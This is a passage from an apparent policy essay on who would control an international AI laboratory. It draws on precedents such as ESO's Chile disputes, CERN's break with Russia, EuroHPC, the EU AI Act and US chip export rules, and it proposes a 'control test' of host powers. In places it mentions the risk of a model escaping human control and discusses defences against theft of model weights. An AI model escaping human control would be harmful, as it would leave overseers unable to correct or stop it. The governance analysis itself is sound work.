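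The two sides signed the new agreement on 18 April 1995. Down To Earth's *Chile* (1995) attributes the government's intervention to ESO's threat to leave. The threat probably helped, but the broad terms dated from the previous November, and the ambassadors of ESO's eight member states had also been pressing the government.

Chile's treasury later paid the Latorre family $8.8 million to end the lawsuits. ESO gave up its claim for the stoppages, which had cost it about DM 8 million. The government could not order judges to drop the case, but it could settle with the family for a sum that was small compared with the value of the telescope. Chile gained observing time and better labour terms from the dispute, but had to pay for land that it had given away.

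The settlement helped Chile win later projects. ESO's *Basic Texts* (2012) includes agreements with Chile on two of them, the ALMA radio observatory and the Extremely Large Telescope. Chile would have had a much weaker claim to either if it had pushed ESO to move the VLT to Namibia.

### The INNA project

ESO's next serious dispute at Paranal began when AES Andes, a private, American-owned energy company, planned an industrial complex called INNA, with solar and wind parks, a few kilometres from the telescopes. ESO calculated that the complex could increase light pollution by up to 35%, and vibrations from the wind turbines would also have disturbed observations. ESO's ownership of the land around the peak was meant to keep such activities away, but light from neighbouring land could still reach the telescopes.

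AES Andes needed environmental approval for INNA, so the government could stop the project. In December 2025, Reinhard Genzel, a Nobel laureate in physics, and nearly 30 other astronomers asked the government to move INNA elsewhere, according to *Nobel Laureate Reinhard Genzel Leads Global Astronomers' Urgent Call* from the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics. AES Andes announced in January 2026 that it was abandoning the project.

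Universe Today's *Chile's Paranal Observatory Saved from Industrial Development* credits the government of President José Antonio Kast with saving the observatory, but Kast did not take office until March. *Paranal*, from the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics, credits the astronomers' protests. That explanation is more plausible, although Genzel is one of the institute's directors, and companies also drop projects for commercial reasons.

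ESO could not credibly have threatened to leave this time, because all four VLT telescopes were working at Paranal and the Extremely Large Telescope was under construction nearby. ESO's leverage came from its measurements, astronomers' public support and Chile's interest in future telescopes. Chile hosts about 40% of the world's ground-based astronomical facilities, according to Universe Today, so damage to the skies over Paranal could have discouraged other observatories too. The cost-of-leaving rule leaves out this kind of influence because it covers only two choices, paying or leaving.

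### CERN's break with Russia

In a political rupture, unlike a dispute over terms, one side may want to end the relationship almost regardless of the consequences. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's members were able to end most of their cooperation with Russia largely because Russia had never been a member. It was an observer without a vote, and its institutes worked at CERN under a cooperation agreement that either side could decline to renew.

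CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and later decided to let its agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists from Russian institutes lost their access, although some had already moved to institutes in other countries. The long notice gave CERN time to find other people to run equipment that Russian teams had looked after.

The decision was up to the whole Council, so the two hosts could not have expelled or protected Russia on their own. The Council could also expel a full member that failed to meet its essential obligations, but only if two-thirds of all members agreed.

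Russian institutes had built parts of the detectors for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Those parts stayed in use because removing them would have meant taking the detectors apart. Russia therefore had less leverage there than at ITER, where the other members still needed its components.

### Dubna, where Russia is the host

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research is in Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union and its allies founded it in 1956, and it is still an international organisation. Russia pays about four-fifths of the budget. Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine left after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

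These governments could stop paying and bring their scientists home, but they could not do to Russia at Dubna what CERN's members had done at Geneva. Each member of the institute has one vote, so the others could in theory outvote Russia. But even if they had all voted against Russia, the institute would still have been on Russian territory and would have lost most of its money.

Their departure also put little financial pressure on Russia. If the leaving members had together paid a tenth of the budget, Russia could have covered the gap by raising its own payment by an eighth. The accelerators stayed in Dubna, and the institute kept building a new collider. Russia lost partners, expertise and some of the institute's international standing, but these losses may matter more to Russia's scientists than to its government.

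| | CERN | Dubna |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's position | Observer with a cooperation agreement | Host, member and main payer |
| Who could exclude whom | The members could exclude Russia | The other members could not realistically exclude Russia |
| How the break happened | The Council let the agreement expire | Individual governments left |
| What happened to the equipment | Russian-built parts stayed in the detectors | The accelerators stayed in Russia |

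In both cases the equipment stayed where it was, regardless of who had paid for it. CERN's Council also kept its separate agreement with the Dubna institute. Because the institute is legally an international organisation, some scientists in Russia kept a link to CERN that Russian national institutes had lost.

### Clauses that help

An arbitration clause is most useful when the opponent is the host government, as it was in EMBL's tax dispute with Germany. ESO's 1963 agreement also provides for arbitration with Chile, according to ESO's *"Clouds" Above Paranal* (1994). But an award would not have bound the Latorre family, and a tribunal could hardly have met before the police reached the gate. Founders could ask for an arbitrator who can issue temporary orders within days. They should also require the host to defend the organisation against any private claim to the site and to pay the compensation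 if the claim succeeds. The host would then have a reason to check who owns the land before giving it away.

Staged payments let funders withhold money and equipment until the host has kept its promises. Suppose the funders divide a €1 billion project into five equal stages and start each one only after the host has met its conditions, such as clear title to the land or working customs arrangements. A host that breaks its word after two stages puts €600 million of future spending at risk. ESO could have withheld equipment in a similar way in August 1994, when about 500 tonnes of parts for the first telescope dome were still in Europe. Its Council chose to ship them to stay on schedule, although it was still worried about ESO's legal status. Staging stops working after construction, when the funders can withhold only running costs.

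A second site makes leaving cheaper by shortening the delay. If the €1 billion laboratory in the earlier example could move to a prepared site in another country in one year instead of three, leaving would cost €700 million instead of €900 million. The funders would have to decide whether that €200 million reduction, and the better terms it might bring, justified the expense of keeping the site ready. The site has to be abroad to help against a host's courts, as ESO's land at Vizcachas shows. An AI laboratory could also take its model weights and perhaps its chips with it.

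Rules on dividing assets need to cover the different ways a partnership can end. Under ESO's convention, a member that withdraws has no claim on the organisation's assets or on the money it has paid. This discourages members from leaving over a minor quarrel and protects those that stay. At a facility like Dubna, though, the same rule would reward a host whose conduct had driven the others out. Founders could make an exception for members that leave because the host has broken the agreement.

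Since 1995, Chile has been obliged to compensate ESO for installations that cannot be moved if it ends their agreement and this forces ESO to stop its activities in the country. With that compensation, ESO would mainly lose time. But the clause applies only if Chile formally ends the agreement, and a host can make work impossible without doing so, through court orders or customs delays. A stronger clause would treat any obstruction lasting longer than, say, six months as termination.

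The founders should also agree in advance how to value the buildings. One simple method is to write off their cost evenly over their expected life. If the buildings cost €600 million and were meant to last 30 years, a host that forced the organisation out after 10 years would owe €400 million. The host may refuse to pay after such a break, so the founders could require it to keep a deposit or a bank guarantee in a third country from the start.

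## How current AI projects and proposals handle hosting

Seven European governments now face many of the same decisions as the founders of CERN and ITER. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the French presidency's statement *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the governments want a non-profit laboratory for research that takes too long to attract venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have.

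### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Its private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The governments also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers. That equals about 11,400 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, running continuously.

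This is very little compared with what the largest technology companies spend. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, which equals EFAI's first billion euros about every two days. The comparison is a little unfair, because Amazon has to build its own data centres and EFAI will use computers that governments provide. But if an hour on one chip is worth €2, the promised computing time is worth €200 million a year. Even if that comes on top of the cash, EFAI would have about €400 million a year, less than Amazon's capital spending in a day.

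EFAI's founders hope to find new methods instead of building larger language models. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document from February 2026, apparently for the same project, that lists AI agents, reinforcement learning and "world models" (which predict how their surroundings will change) as possible research topics. Some of this work may need less computing power than the largest commercial models do.

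EFAI's founders have not settled most hosting questions. In February the project had no location or leader. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the governments still have to decide what each will contribute. They plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that three or more EU countries can form with the Commission's approval. Until that body exists, no binding text sets EFAI's seat, voting rules or safety rules.

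The founders must choose a seat before the Commission can approve the consortium. When the European Commission (2025) set up an EDIC for open-source digital tools, its decision placed the seat in Paris. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, four of EFAI's founders, created that consortium, so they already know the procedure.

An EDIC would leave the host with more power than a treaty organisation would. The law of the country where the EDIC has its seat applies to matters that EU law does not cover, as it does for the European Spallation Source in Sweden. The host can treat an EDIC as an international body for value added tax, but EU rules do not give the consortium general immunity from the host's courts or police. Companies may join an EDIC if its statutes allow it, but the member states must together hold most of the votes. EFAI's private partners could therefore supply most of the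 money and still be unable to outvote the governments, though they could threaten to stop paying.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. That is four to seven months after the launch, whereas ITER's members needed eighteen months just to agree on a site. The Commission has promised to speed up its approvals, but if the statutes are late, an existing institute or a new company will probably have to hire the first staff and sign the first contracts. The country where this happens would have an advantage when the members chose a permanent seat. The members could reduce this advantage by setting an end date for any temporary arrangement before it begins.

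EFAI already has an advisory committee, which could influence the choice of host before any government can vote. Its members include Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). If the committee helps choose the first research projects, it will also help determine which computers and specialists the laboratory needs, and so which countries could host it.

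EFAI's commitment to open science also affects what a host could gain. If the laboratory publishes its model weights, a host has little reason to seize them, because anyone can download a copy. But nobody can recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous, so the founders need a rule on who decides whether to publish. Then, if a host dislikes a decision, the founders can at least hold it to a procedure it accepted.

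### How EuroHPC shares its supercomputers

Governments may gain more leverage over EFAI by supplying computing time than by hosting its seat. At €2 an hour, five years of computing time would be worth €1 billion, which is more than the private partners have pledged. The governments would deliver it gradually, so any of them could threaten to withhold its share throughout that period.

Much of Europe's public computing power for AI comes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers jointly with national governments. Three of the largest are in EFAI countries: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany.

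EuroHPC separates owning a machine from hosting it. Under its founding regulation of 2021, it invites countries to propose a hosting entity, usually a national computing centre, and signs a hosting agreement with the entity it selects. EuroHPC then buys and owns the supercomputer. The hosting entity supplies the building and power, runs the machine and supports its users. After several years, EuroHPC can transfer ownership to the hosting entity.

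Luxembourg is using this arrangement for MeluXina-AI, a supercomputer designed for AI. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in July that it had signed the purchase contract with a supplier, E4 Computer Engineering, and that LuxProvide, a Luxembourg company, would host and operate the machine. Luxembourg is helping to pay for the machine, although it will not own it at first. The government needed parliament's permission to spend the money. According to the Chambre des Députés' *Résumé du projet de loi N° 8518* (2025), the bill let the government help finance the purchase, hosting and running of the supercomputer, as well as a national "AI Factory" that helps people use it.

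Each funder receives computing time in proportion to what it pays. Suppose a supercomputer costs €200 million to buy and run. The EU pays €100 million, the host country €50 million, and five other countries €10 million each. The EU gets half of the computing time, the host a quarter, and each of the others 5%. LUMI works much like this. The EU receives half of the time, and eleven countries divide the rest.

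EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of computing time through open calls, and each country decides who may use its own share. EuroHPC's governing board sets the access rules for the EU's share, and the Commission holds half of the board's votes, so a host cannot change those rules alone. The hosting entity must account for the time it provides and submit to audits. If EuroHPC and the hosting entity disagree about the hosting agreement, the Court of Justice of the European Union decides. That is fairer to the other funders than using the host's courts, although a judgment would probably come too late to save a training run the host had interrupted.

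EuroHPC's ownership of the machines also gives them some legal protection. As an EU body, EuroHPC has the EU's privileges, so a national court cannot seize its property without permission from the Court of Justice. This protection may not extend to a model that EFAI has trained and stored on a EuroHPC supercomputer. A national institution also runs the building that houses the machine, and its staff could disconnect a user within minutes, even if the hosting agreement prohibited it.

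These rules could cause two difficulties for EFAI. First, a government can promise only its own share of a supercomputer. In the example above, the host could offer EFAI up to a quarter of the time, but EFAI could get time from the EU's half only through EuroHPC's procedures. Second, spreading the hours across seven countries would make it hard to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. JUPITER has about 24,000 chips, and EFAI's total computing time would occupy nearly half of them for a year. If EFAI needed many chips in one place, the country with the largest computer would gain leverage even if another country had the seat. If EFAI mainly ran small experiments, it could move them between countries, and no single host could stop its work.

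### The gigafactory competition

The EU is also holding a contest for much larger data centres. On 30 July 2026 it opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories, which Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) describes as sites for training the next generation of AI. Each should have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to The Good Lobby, a European campaign group. If the chips were equally fast, one gigafactory would have about nine times the computing power that governments have offered EFAI.

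Companies will have more control over the EU's AI gigafactories than over a EuroHPC supercomputer. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that industry will lead the projects, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. If seven sites shared the money equally, each would receive about €1.4 billion in public money and €2.9 billion from investors. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* describes an earlier, less specific plan, announced by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in February 2025, to mobilise €20 billion for several sites.

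Companies and their partners had until 12 November to bid, and the EU is expected to choose the winners in early 2027. The Good Lobby names Vienna, Prague and the Spanish town of Móra la Nova among the places that want a site. Competition lets the EU favour bids with better access for universities or stronger security, but it weakens the would-be hosts, because a company that dislikes one host's terms can look for another. The hosts may have more leverage after construction, when the company depends on their electricity supply and planning decisions.

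A gigafactory is a poor model for an international laboratory because its purpose is to rent computing power to many customers. The host country's police could reach the machines that hold customers' model weights, although the country would gain no vote over what the customers train. The call allows several countries to bid together. For EFAI or a larger laboratory, renting from a gigafactory with sites in two countries would be safer than renting from one in a single country, provided that either site could run the laboratory's work alone.

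### What the AI Act covers before release

The EU AI Act would give the host little control over a model before its release. The Act, which became law in 2024, exempts research, testing and development done before an AI system or model is put on the market or into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law, including data protection law, still applies. A second exemption covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

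EFAI could train a model that falls under the Act's special rules for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, so 11,400 of them would reach the threshold in about 25 days. EFAI's public computing time would be enough for about 14 such models a year, if it could use all the chips together.

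A developer that plans to release such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold, and the developer may know this before training ends. It must also assess the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A laboratory with no plans to release its model could argue that it is not a "provider" under the Act and therefore has none of these duties. That would leave a powerful unreleased model outside the Act's safety rules, even though someone could steal it or it could escape the laboratory's control and cause harm.

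Internal use is harder to classify. The Act counts an organisation's own use of an AI system as putting it into service. If EFAI used its model to screen job applicants, it would clearly be doing more than research, and the Act would treat this as a high-risk use. If it used the same model to design AI experiments, it could rely on the exemption for scientific research, even though using AI to develop more powerful AI may be more dangerous than using it to screen applicants.

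Non-profit status would not settle whether the Act applies either. The Act covers models supplied free of charge only if they are supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". EFAI might argue that publishing weights for other researchers is not commercial. That argument would be weaker if companies had paid for the model and planned to build products with it, as some of EFAI's partners may. The Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk.

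The Commission, not the host government, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. EFAI's host country would therefore not gain the kind of power that France's nuclear regulator has over ITER. This reduces the risk that the host will use safety as a pretext, but also means that nobody outside the laboratory can require it to stop before a dangerous training run. If EFAI's members want such a hold point, they will have to write it into the statutes or the contracts for computing time.

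### Four proposals for a larger laboratory

Researchers have proposed much more ambitious projects than EFAI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis set out the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Three more followed in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a plan for a "CERN for AI". Forethought proposed an international project modelled on Intelsat's early years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed Open Global Investment, under which people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies that develop AGI.

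| | Likely location | Who decides | Main source of the host's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A secure site that the members agree on | The member states | It holds the only laboratory allowed to build advanced AI |
| CERN for AI | The EU | The EU and the other partners | National control of land and power, within EU law |
| Intelsat-style project | The voting formula leaves it open | Member states, with 52% of the votes for the United States | A majority of the votes too, if the United States is the host |
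| Open Global Investment | Wherever the companies operate, now mainly the United States | The companies, under the host government's rules | Its laws, regulators and taxes |

MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, while still allowing AI for narrow tasks. Hausenloy and his colleagues argued that a single secure laboratory devoted to safety would greatly reduce the danger of a system escaping human control. They did not try to show how to persuade governments to accept the moratorium. Persuading them has become harder since 2023, because American and Chinese companies have built far more capable systems and would now have to stop.

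MAGIC's monopoly would also make the choice of host unusually important. ITER's members could in theory build another reactor, and ESO looked at sites in Namibia when its work in Chile was at risk. If MAGIC's host blocked foreign staff, the other members would have to rebuild the laboratory before they could resume work, and until then the host might have the world's only advanced AI. A monopoly would therefore need at least two working sites, each with a copy of the weights, and probably strict inspections at both.

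*Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, recommends setting up the laboratory under EU law as a Joint Undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC has. The centre made this recommendation after asking The Good Lobby to compare the legal options. It argues that a Joint Undertaking, which would be created under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, would make the laboratory accountable while leaving it flexible enough to work like a start-up. The laboratory would also have the EU's legal privileges, so it would be better protected from its host than it would be as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC).

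The plan would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, whereas EFAI has announced little more than €1 billion in total. The EU, member countries and companies would pay most of the plan's cost. The laboratory would earn the rest from industry programmes, technology licences and renting out computing power, so the founding regulation should specify whether such income is exempt from tax.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* gives further reasons for a non-profit laboratory. Without investors to satisfy, its researchers could try unusual ideas and would face less pressure to release models early. The centre also suggests bringing in Canada, Switzerland and Britain for their money, skills and infrastructure. But a Joint Undertaking suits these countries badly, because the Commission would propose its founding rules, EU governments would adopt them and the EU's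 court would interpret them. Unless the founding regulation gave the three countries voting rights like those of ITER's non-European members, they would be paying for a laboratory whose rules the EU could change without them.

Forethought argues that the United States, which leads in frontier AI, would be unlikely to join a project that other countries could use to overrule it. Its proposal would therefore give the United States control, with 52% of the votes, and give its partners a stake in the results and some say over how the project worked. Forethought sees Intelsat as evidence that other governments will accept American leadership on those terms, particularly if the alternative is a purely American system.

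Under a simple majority, however, 52% of the votes would give the United States all the power on the Banzhaf index, as Comsat's 61% did for ordinary decisions at Intelsat. A higher threshold for important decisions would help the partners. If releasing a model needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points more from its partners, and partners with about 70% of the remaining votes could block the release. Which decisions need the larger majority would therefore matter more to the partners than a few extra votes.

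The American majority would be more worrying if the laboratory were also in the United States, because the same government could then win the votes, control visas and send police to the data centre. Placing the laboratory elsewhere would put visas and policing under another government, although the United States could still restrict chip exports. Forethought can fairly reply that a partner with a minority stake has more influence than it would have over an American project with no foreign members. That makes the proposal attractive to governments with no realistic chance of building frontier AI themselves, but it is a weak reason for Europe to give up a project of its own.

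Bostrom's Open Global Investment would have private companies, rather than a new laboratory, develop AGI under rules set by the host government. Investors worldwide could own shares in these companies. He argues that this could start quickly, because it relies on existing companies and familiar law, and that it would spread the gains more widely than a national project. It might also reduce the temptation to race, since a government whose citizens owned part of the leading company would lose money if that company failed.

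Share ownership would do much less to spread control. A country that bought €1 billion of shares in a company worth €1 trillion would have 0.1% of the votes, and even a majority of shareholders must obey the host's laws. The host could also take part of the foreign investors' gains by raising taxes, without seizing any assets. Suppose foreigners owned 60% of a company with annual profits of €100 billion, and the host raised its profits tax by 10 percentage points. The company would pay another €10 billion a year, and €6 billion of that would come from the foreign owners' share.

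This is the obsolescing bargain that Vernon described, applied to an AI company instead of a mine. Investment treaties could entitle foreign shareholders to compensation if the host seized the company, but they usually leave governments free to raise taxes that apply to everyone. Compensation also would not give a foreign government access to the model or let it stop an unsafe training run. A government that mainly wants a share of the profits could accept those limits, but one worried about safety would need separate rights to inspect the company's work, because publicly traded shares do not include them.

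## Testing who would control an international AI laboratory

Proposals for an international AI laboratory usually specify who would vote and who would pay, but give much less detail on who could shut it down or take it over. Founders can find out by listing what the laboratory needs and who could take each of those things away.

### The control test

Eight powers matter most: cutting off electricity, entering the site, detaining or excluding staff, revoking a licence, stopping the supply of chips, copying or deleting the model weights, appointing the director, and stopping payments. For each one, founders should ask who holds it, how quickly it takes effect, what law forbids its use, and what physically prevents its use.

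The test should identify the office that holds each power, not just the country. French ministers cannot order the nuclear regulator to stop ITER, so counting its power as theirs would exaggerate their control. How fast an office can act matters mainly in comparison with how fast a remedy is available, because a tribunal that needs three months to meet is little help against a government that can act in an afternoon.

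The host country would have practical control over the laboratory's electricity, even if the host agreement forbade it to cut the supply. CERN's 1955 agreement with Switzerland has no clause forbidding this. A laboratory with 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts if each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts. The host's grid operator could cut that off in seconds. Batteries would last for minutes. Diesel generators would burn about 35,000 litres an hour, roughly one full road tanker, and the host's police could stop the tankers.

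Founders also need to distinguish a host's ability to stop the laboratory from its ability to take it over. A government that cuts the electricity interrupts a training run but gains nothing it can use, and the laboratory can later resume from its last saved copy. To take over, a government would need the model's weights, the keys that decrypt them, enough chips, enough electricity, and enough people who understand the system. A host that can obtain all five is much more dangerous to its partners than one that can only stop the work.

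### How the laboratory differs from a collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider runs in a tunnel that CERN dug in the 1980s for an earlier machine. An AI laboratory's most expensive equipment, its chips, would lose its value within a few years. Suppose the founders spend €1 billion on buildings and power lines and €2 billion on chips that lose value evenly over four years. If the host seized the chips after two years, the founders would lose chips worth €1 billion. After four years they would lose almost nothing, because they would have to buy new chips anyway.

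The cost-of-leaving rule implies that the host's leverage would rise with each delivery of chips and fall until the next one. The founders could best resist a demand just before new chips were due, but they would lose more from a delay than the members of a physics laboratory would.

The biggest difference between an AI laboratory and a collider is that the laboratory's model weights can be copied. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese article on export controls, names three models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At 2 bytes each, 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes, which a line carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy in about 53 minutes. Resuming an interrupted training run requires more data, because the software also records how each parameter has been changing. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, that comes to 28 terabytes,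 which would take a little over six hours to copy on the same line.

Copies of the weights held abroad protect the funders if the host deletes the weights or closes the site, but not if the host keeps a copy for itself. The funders could never be sure that the host had destroyed such a copy. Limiting the outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second would increase the time needed to transfer the weights from 53 minutes to 37 days, giving guards time to notice a remote theft. It would not slow down police who carried the drives out of the building. Encryption is a better defence against physical seizure, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so this defence is weakest while the laboratory is working.

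### Leverage through export controls

Sastry and colleagues contrast models and data, which are easy to share, with chips, which a seller can refuse to deliver. A few companies also dominate several steps in making chips. A state can therefore have leverage over the laboratory without hosting or funding it.

The United States is the clearest example. Its current chip export rules, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. The rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues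 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS also formally abolished a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had announced in January 2025 but nobody had enforced. A laboratory in Finland or Switzerland would therefore not need a licence merely because of its location. That could change quickly, because the Commerce Secretary can add any country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS released the November rule only days before it took effect and is taking public comments afterwards.

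Another part of the rule depends on who uses the chips, wherever the data centre is. Sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to organisations based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Before this rule, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

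The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. China is a member of ITER. If it also joined an AI laboratory with 100,000 H100s, the laboratory would probably need American approval before Chinese institutes could use even 1% of its computing power, whether or not the United States had helped fund it. According to BIS (2026), the limit is meant to stop countries from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls, but the wording would also cover an international laboratory.

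Buying chips made outside the United States would offer little protection, because the rules still apply worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, according to Morrison Foerster. The EU faces the same problem with its planned gigafactories, whose chips will still come from America, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

This leverage is strong but takes effect slowly. In May, in guidance on sales to companies from embargoed countries, BIS (2026) told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice. The November rule gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one risk losing access to future chips. A laboratory that was refused new chips could keep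 running its existing machines, but if it had planned to double its computing power every year, it would have half of what it had planned after one year and a quarter after two.

American policy is also hard to plan around. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Ten months later it tightened the rules on remote access. A laboratory with a ten-year programme would need the United States to commit to supply in a treaty, and even then the supply would depend on whether the government of the day honoured it.

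China may gain similar leverage through software. In October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026). The ministries were still asking for comments on the draft, although the headline of *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) suggests that the restrictions are already in force. 荣 explains that a model's core technology would need approval for export if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations or ranked among the world's ten best. Published models would be exempt, and foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. An international laboratory that wanted to install an unpublished Chinese model on its own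 machines would need China's permission.

China has already stopped a deal between companies based in two other countries. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta, an American company, announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. China probably prevailed because Manus had developed its technology there and still had ties to the country. Founders should therefore ask where the laboratory's software and staff come from, as well as its chips.

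### Emergency and national security powers

A host might stop a laboratory without openly breaking its agreement. During an electricity shortage, the host could ration power to large users, and a data centre that draws 140 megawatts would be an obvious candidate. In a war, it might requisition the chips. Host agreements often allow for such cases. CERN's agreement with Switzerland, for example, lets the Swiss government judge when Switzerland's security requires action.

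Even without such a clause, customary international law can excuse a breach that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A host that believed a model was about to escape human control could use this argument to justify cutting the power, but it would find it much harder to justify also copying the weights.

Inviolability would make a raid or seizure unlawful. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) explains that inviolability, unlike immunity, applies even when there are no legal proceedings and obliges the host to protect the premises as well as stay out of them. But it does not entitle a laboratory to electricity, visas or a licence, or bind countries that have not agreed to it.

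It also provides no physical protection. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) reports that drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, and that the damage disrupted airports and a stock market. A host could fail to protect a laboratory even if it wanted to, and a frontier AI laboratory would be a more tempting target than most data centres.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia tested a form of treaty protection for servers when it set up a "data embassy" in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017. It keeps copies of essential government data there in case an attack destroys the originals. e-Estonia, the country's digital government programme, says the servers can also run the most critical public services. Monaco launched a similar facility in Luxembourg in 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

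The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) gives Estonia less authority over its data centre in Luxembourg than Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, claimed when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The treaty applies international and EU law, and Luxembourg's own law fills any gaps. The Luxembourg government also told parliament that the data centre was not legally an embassy.

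Applying the control test to the treaty gives a mixed result:

- **Entry:** Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's approval. The treaty presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety, but it has no general security exception like CERN's.
- **Equipment and data:** Luxembourg may not search or requisition either of them. The treaty treats the data as Estonian state archives and lets Estonia encrypt its communications.
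- **Electricity:** Luxembourg must provide the premises "in full working condition". That arguably includes power, but no clause mentions it.
- **Staff:** No one who works there receives personal immunity, so the police could arrest an engineer outside the building.
- **Disputes:** Either country can start binding arbitration. If one side does not name an arbitrator within three months, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so.
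- **Ending the agreement:** Either side can leave on 24 months' notice. That is ample time to move a room of servers but might be too short to build a large data centre with its own grid connection.

The treaty also requires Luxembourg, if the agreement ends and nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative, to protect the data as it would its own archives and give them only to a legal representative of Estonia. AI laboratories should prepare for a similar situation. They could use a clause like this one to settle who should receive the weights if a laboratory's council broke up or two groups each claimed to be the council.

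Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is safer than its legal text alone would make it, for three reasons. Estonia has the originals at home, so its government could keep working if it lost the copies. It can keep the keys to encrypted backups outside Luxembourg. Luxembourg also has little use for Estonia's land register. The first two advantages would also apply to a laboratory's backup store of encrypted weights, so the data embassy is a good model for that site, but the site where the laboratory trains its models would have none of the three.

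Luxembourg's later agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross, in force since September 2023, fills some gaps. It bans interference "by cyber means" and covers data in commercial data centres as well as government ones. Luxembourg also promised to exclude Red Cross data from any agreement it makes with another state that lets foreign governments request data directly from companies. American law, for example, can allow other governments to make such requests to American companies, and a company may have to keep a request secret from its customer. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the Red Cross, acknowledge that it still depends on its host to some extent. Luxembourg controls the networks that carry the data and may be better able to detect an attack.

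Nighat criticises data embassies for treating legal jurisdiction as a substitute for physical control. She also notes that Estonia relied on foreign technology companies, including Microsoft and Dell EMC. Her criticism applies more strongly to a laboratory that needs new chips every year than to a backup that Estonia can leave untouched. It also applies to countries that offer such legal protection through national law, as Bahrain has since 2018, because a host can change its own law without anyone else's consent.

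### First design: one site in a small state

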